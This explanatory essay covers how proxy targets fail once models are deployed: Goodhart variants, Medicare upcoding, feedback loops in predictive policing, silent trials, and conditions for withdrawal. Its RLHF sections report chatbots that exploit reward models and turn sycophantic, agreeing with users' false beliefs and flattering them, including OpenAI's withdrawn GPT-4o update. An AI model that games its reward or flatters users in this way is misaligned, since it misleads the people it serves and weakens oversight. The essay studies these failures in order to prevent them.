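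The group a model serves worst may not be the group that is worst off. A model might miss more heart attacks among wealthy patients with unusual symptoms than among poor patients with typical ones. Good predictions also don't help people who can't act on them. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases in both group A and group B, but 90% of the flagged patients in A can get to a follow-up appointment and only half of those in B can. Then 72 of every 100 true cases in A receive care, compared with 40 in B. Comparing detection rates would show no gap. Pfohl and colleagues similarly hold that fairness depends on what an intervention does for people, not on the model alone.

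Levelling down is less of a worry when the number of places is fixed. If the clinic's nurse can help ten patients, a place that one patient loses goes to another, so correcting a gap in need always helps someone. In that case, it makes sense to require that people with the same score have the same need. In triage, where the hospital can usually look at one more patient, a minimum sensitivity for every group is the better requirement. If sensitivity still differs between groups that meet the minimum, that is a reason to look for a flaw in the label or the data before anyone adjusts the model.

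## Can a proxy that passes the check fail once the model is in use?

The review described earlier compares scores with need in records of past cases from before anyone acted on the scores. Once the model is in use, the organisation and the people who gain or lose from the scores can act in ways that change what the records mean. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

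### Four ways a proxy and its goal come apart

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a measure M equals the goal G plus random error, the people with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a lucky error. For bell-shaped distributions and errors that average zero,

expected G = average + (M − average) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

If the errors vary as much as need does, patients who measure 20 points above the mean have a true need that is, on average, only 10 points above it. The nurse still gets sicker patients than she would if they were picked at random. The chart of need against score also shows the shortfall in advance, so this is the least worrying of the four.

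The problem gets worse when a few errors are enormous. If clerks occasionally type an extra zero, the highest bills will mostly be typing mistakes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough, among the top scorers a higher measured value goes with a lower true value.

In *extremal* failure, selection moves into a range where the proxy's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose a hospital checks its cost model on the top 3% of patients and later shrinks the programme to the top 0.1%. Costs in that smaller group may come mainly from a few very expensive drugs, taken by people whose illness is under control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply. A reviewer can guard against it by checking need at the cut-off the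 hospital will use, and again if the cut-off changes.

*Causal* failure happens when the organisation's own intervention changes the proxy but not the outcome. Students who often log in to a course website may be more likely to graduate. If the college makes logging in compulsory, log-ins rise but graduation rates don't, and a model that relies on log-ins no longer identifies the students in trouble. The heart drugs described earlier failed in a similar way, because they suppressed extra heartbeats without making patients safer.

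*Adversarial* failure happens when other people act on their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding cobras. A patient who learns that the clinic offers rides to people who miss visits could miss one on purpose.

### Diagnosis codes that bring in money

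Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans more for sicker members. It measures sickness with a risk score based on the diagnoses the plans report. In traditional Medicare, most payments to doctors don't depend on diagnoses, so doctors have less reason to record every one. Geruso and Layton (2020) estimate in *Upcoding* that people in private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare.

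MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports similar figures in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). It estimates that the gap was about 14% in 2024 and projects that it will be 10% in 2026. It attributes the fall to a new scoring formula meant to reduce the effect of coding differences. Medicare also cuts the plans' scores by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires. MedPAC projects that scores will still be about 4% too high after the cut, and that this will cost $22 billion in 2026.

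Some of the extra diagnoses are real illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare didn't record, and some are fraudulent. MedPAC says it's often impossible to separate the causes with the available data. About half of the gap comes from health risk assessments and from plans' reviews of past medical records (chart reviews), according to a letter by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures (2026) that cites MedPAC's work.

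The size of the gap is disputed. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC – with a grain of salt*, a memo for an industry group, cites an analysis by Medicare's leaders that puts it at only 1.5% to 2%. Geruso and Layton's independent estimate is closer to MedPAC's. Even at the lowest estimate, coding differs where payment depends on it.

A single correction for every plan doesn't solve the problem. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than Medicare's standard cut, while eight organisations coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare. Fiedler (2026), in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, points out that the gap has also tended to grow when policy stays the same.

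People can also make a score less accurate without changing any record, through their choice of whether to enrol. People whose scores overpredict their spending are more likely to join Medicare's private plans, so a score that is right on average for the whole population can be too high for the plans' members. MedPAC projects that this selection will account for $57 billion of Medicare's extra spending on private plans in 2026.

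This matters for the remedy in the health-cost study, which replaced predicted cost with a count of chronic conditions. Because that count depends on diagnosis codes, a hospital that adopted it could rank a patient whose insurer searches old records for diagnoses above an equally sick patient whose insurer doesn't. Blood pressure and laboratory results are harder to inflate, so they are worth keeping as a separate check after the model goes into use.

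### When patrols produce the records

Some police departments use software to decide where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they come across, and those records train the next prediction. Arrests are a biased record of offending, as shown earlier, but this loop can go wrong even if officers record everything they see.

Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, and one in ten patrols in either area comes across an incident. Police used to patrol A more, so the records contain 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. The department has 100 patrols a day.

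| What the department does | A's share of records at the start | After 10 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits patrols in proportion to the records | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sends every patrol to the area with more records | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| Splits patrols in proportion, and divides each area's new incidents by its share of patrols | 60% | 53% | 50% |

Under the first plan, 60 patrols find 6 incidents in A and 40 patrols find 4 in B. The new records match the old ones, so the department never learns that the areas are equal. Under the second plan, all 100 patrols find 10 incidents in A and nobody looks in B. A developer who tested this model on the next day's records would find its predictions perfect.

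The third plan corrects for where the patrols went, which gives 10 for both areas (6 ÷ 0.6 and 4 ÷ 0.4). The same correction can't work for the second plan, because an area with no patrols has no new records to adjust.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that if crime rates differ at all, the proportional plan also eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. This can take a long time. Suppose patrols find crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other. If each area starts with 100 records and the department has 100 patrols a day, the paper's model implies that the second area's share of patrols would take nearly four years to reach even 60%.

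The loop moved faster in the paper's simulation of Oakland, California, which used estimates of drug use and gradually dropped old records. When patrols were split between the two busiest areas, the busiest should have received 56.7% of them but ended up with all of them.

Residents' crime reports don't depend on where officers go, so including them weakens the loop. If these reports get half the weight, the paper's formula gives Oakland's busiest area about 60% of patrols, much closer to 56.7%. But this assumes residents report crime equally well everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't. Their results come from simulations, so they show how the loop arises but not how often it has misdirected real patrols.

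### Models trained on approval

Many chatbots learn from a proxy too. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developers want true and useful answers, but they use people's approval as a proxy for those qualities and the reward model's score as a proxy for approval.

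Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the gap between the score and the approval. Because human ratings are expensive, they had a large reward model play the part of the human raters and trained smaller ones on its choices. In one test, they generated n answers, kept the one that a small model scored highest, and looked up its "true" score from the large model. The gain in true score followed

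R = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5, although the small model's score keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Bell-shaped noise alone would have slowed the rise in true score but never reversed it, so something worse than ordinary regressional failure was at work.

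Collecting more ratings helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far developers let the chatbot move from its starting point. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted dependence on M closely, although for the smallest reward models a plain log M fitted about as well. If the square-root rule held exactly, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion. It also gives developers a stopping rule, because letting K grow faster than log M risks optimizing for the reward model's mistakes.

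Both studies used another model as the judge, so they measure how well a reward model follows its raters, not whether the raters approve of the right things.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, examine that second problem. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. With r for the reward and β now for the strength of optimization, training in its ideal form changes the rate of any behaviour g by

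Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

measured over the original chatbot's answers. Suppose the chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores the same amount above every correction. If training doubles the odds of agreeing, the rate rises to 33%. If the developers then double β, the odds are four times the original and the rate reaches 50%.

To measure how often rewards favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others, so the reward determines the direction of the change and optimization strengthens it. Developers could subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, but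 they would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and the chatbot might also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Users can approve of answers that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality.

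### The update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users.

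The trial with users measured thumbs-up ratings and similar signs of approval, so it was unlikely to show that relying on approval was the problem. The expert testers' judgments were the closest thing to a reference outcome. OpenAI later said its decision to release the model was wrong and that it would block future releases over concerns like the testers', even when the metrics were good.

The effects of a faulty reward can spread beyond the setting it was meant for. The reward for "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and that the habit spread to other modes during training. As with the patrols, the model's output had become part of the data for later training.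 According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5, a later model, had already started training and also had the habit. A slight tendency to agree with users would be much harder to notice than mentions of goblins, which are harmless and easy to count.

### Where the check carries over

Reviewers can still ask what the training signal records and how that differs from what the developers want. They can also compare the signal with independent evidence, such as whether answers to factual questions are correct, or whether people were glad a month later that they had followed the advice.

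The step of writing down one ideal target doesn't carry over to a general-purpose chatbot. A chatbot helps one person with a tax form and another with a divorce, and a blunt answer that suits the first may hurt the second. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that with 500 million weekly users, no single default personality could suit everyone. A reviewer can approve a chatbot for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions about their medicines, where the ideal target is correct advice that patients understand. That approval wouldn't cover advice about a marriage.

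Past data are also a weaker guide because the optimization is much stronger. A care programme that takes the top 3% of existing patients selects about one in 33. Gao and colleagues selected one answer in 60,000, and full training can produce answers unlike any the raters saw.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, an organisation runs the model on new cases as they arrive but hides the scores from staff. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound scans of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past cases but 0.50 on 523 new kidney scans, no better than guessing. At the chosen cut-off, it flagged every kidney in the new scans.

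The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the team had trained the model on JPEG images and the new scans were PNG files. Studying the old records more carefully would not have revealed this. Converting the PNG files raised the AUC to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial, with a sensitivity of 97%.

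A smaller drop is common. *DEPLOYR* silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory results, and their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data. *DEPLOYR* recommends basing the final decision on the silent trial's figures.

A silent trial can still miss a bad target. Both trials judged the kidney model by whether a child eventually had an operation, necessary or not. To test that target, the hospital would need a reference outcome, such as independent specialists' judgement of which kidneys were blocked. A silent trial also can't reveal causal or adversarial failure, because nobody acts on the scores.

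### Pilots and conditions for withdrawal

The next stage is a pilot, in which staff see the scores and act on them in a limited setting. The pilot should measure the reference outcome again, including for some people the model didn't select. For the ride scheme, the clinic would phone a random sample of patients after three months and ask whether they had lacked a ride. A police department would keep some patrols random, and an insurer would have doctors examine a sample of patients to check their diagnosis codes.

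Even a good pilot is too short and too small to show everything. Few patients will learn how to get a free ride in three months, and insurers have had years to improve their coding. The reviewer should therefore write down in advance what would end the approval. Kwong and colleagues suggest asking whether there have been changes in how staff collect data, in the patients or in clinical practice, and these questions can become conditions. For the ride scheme, approval could lapse if:

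- the clinic uses the scores for another decision or changes the cut-off;
- the vendor changes the target, the inputs or the way it processes them;
- anyone's pay or funding comes to depend on recorded missed visits;
- the clinic retrains the model on records from after the scheme began, without correcting for its effects;
- fewer than 12% of the patients whom staff phone turn out to lack a ride;
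- a year passes without a new survey.

The 12% comes from the earlier example, in which 17% of patients who scored at least 30% lacked a ride, compared with 9% of all patients. With 900 calls, chance alone would rarely lower the rate from 17% to below 12%.

Written conditions help most when other results look good. Just before a release, OpenAI had to weigh a vague unease among experts against encouraging figures. The decision would have been easier with a rule, agreed months earlier, that such unease would delay a release until someone had investigated it. The clinic also needs someone with the authority to switch the model off, and another way to choose whom to phone. Otherwise, staff will be tempted to keep using the model after its approval has lapsed.
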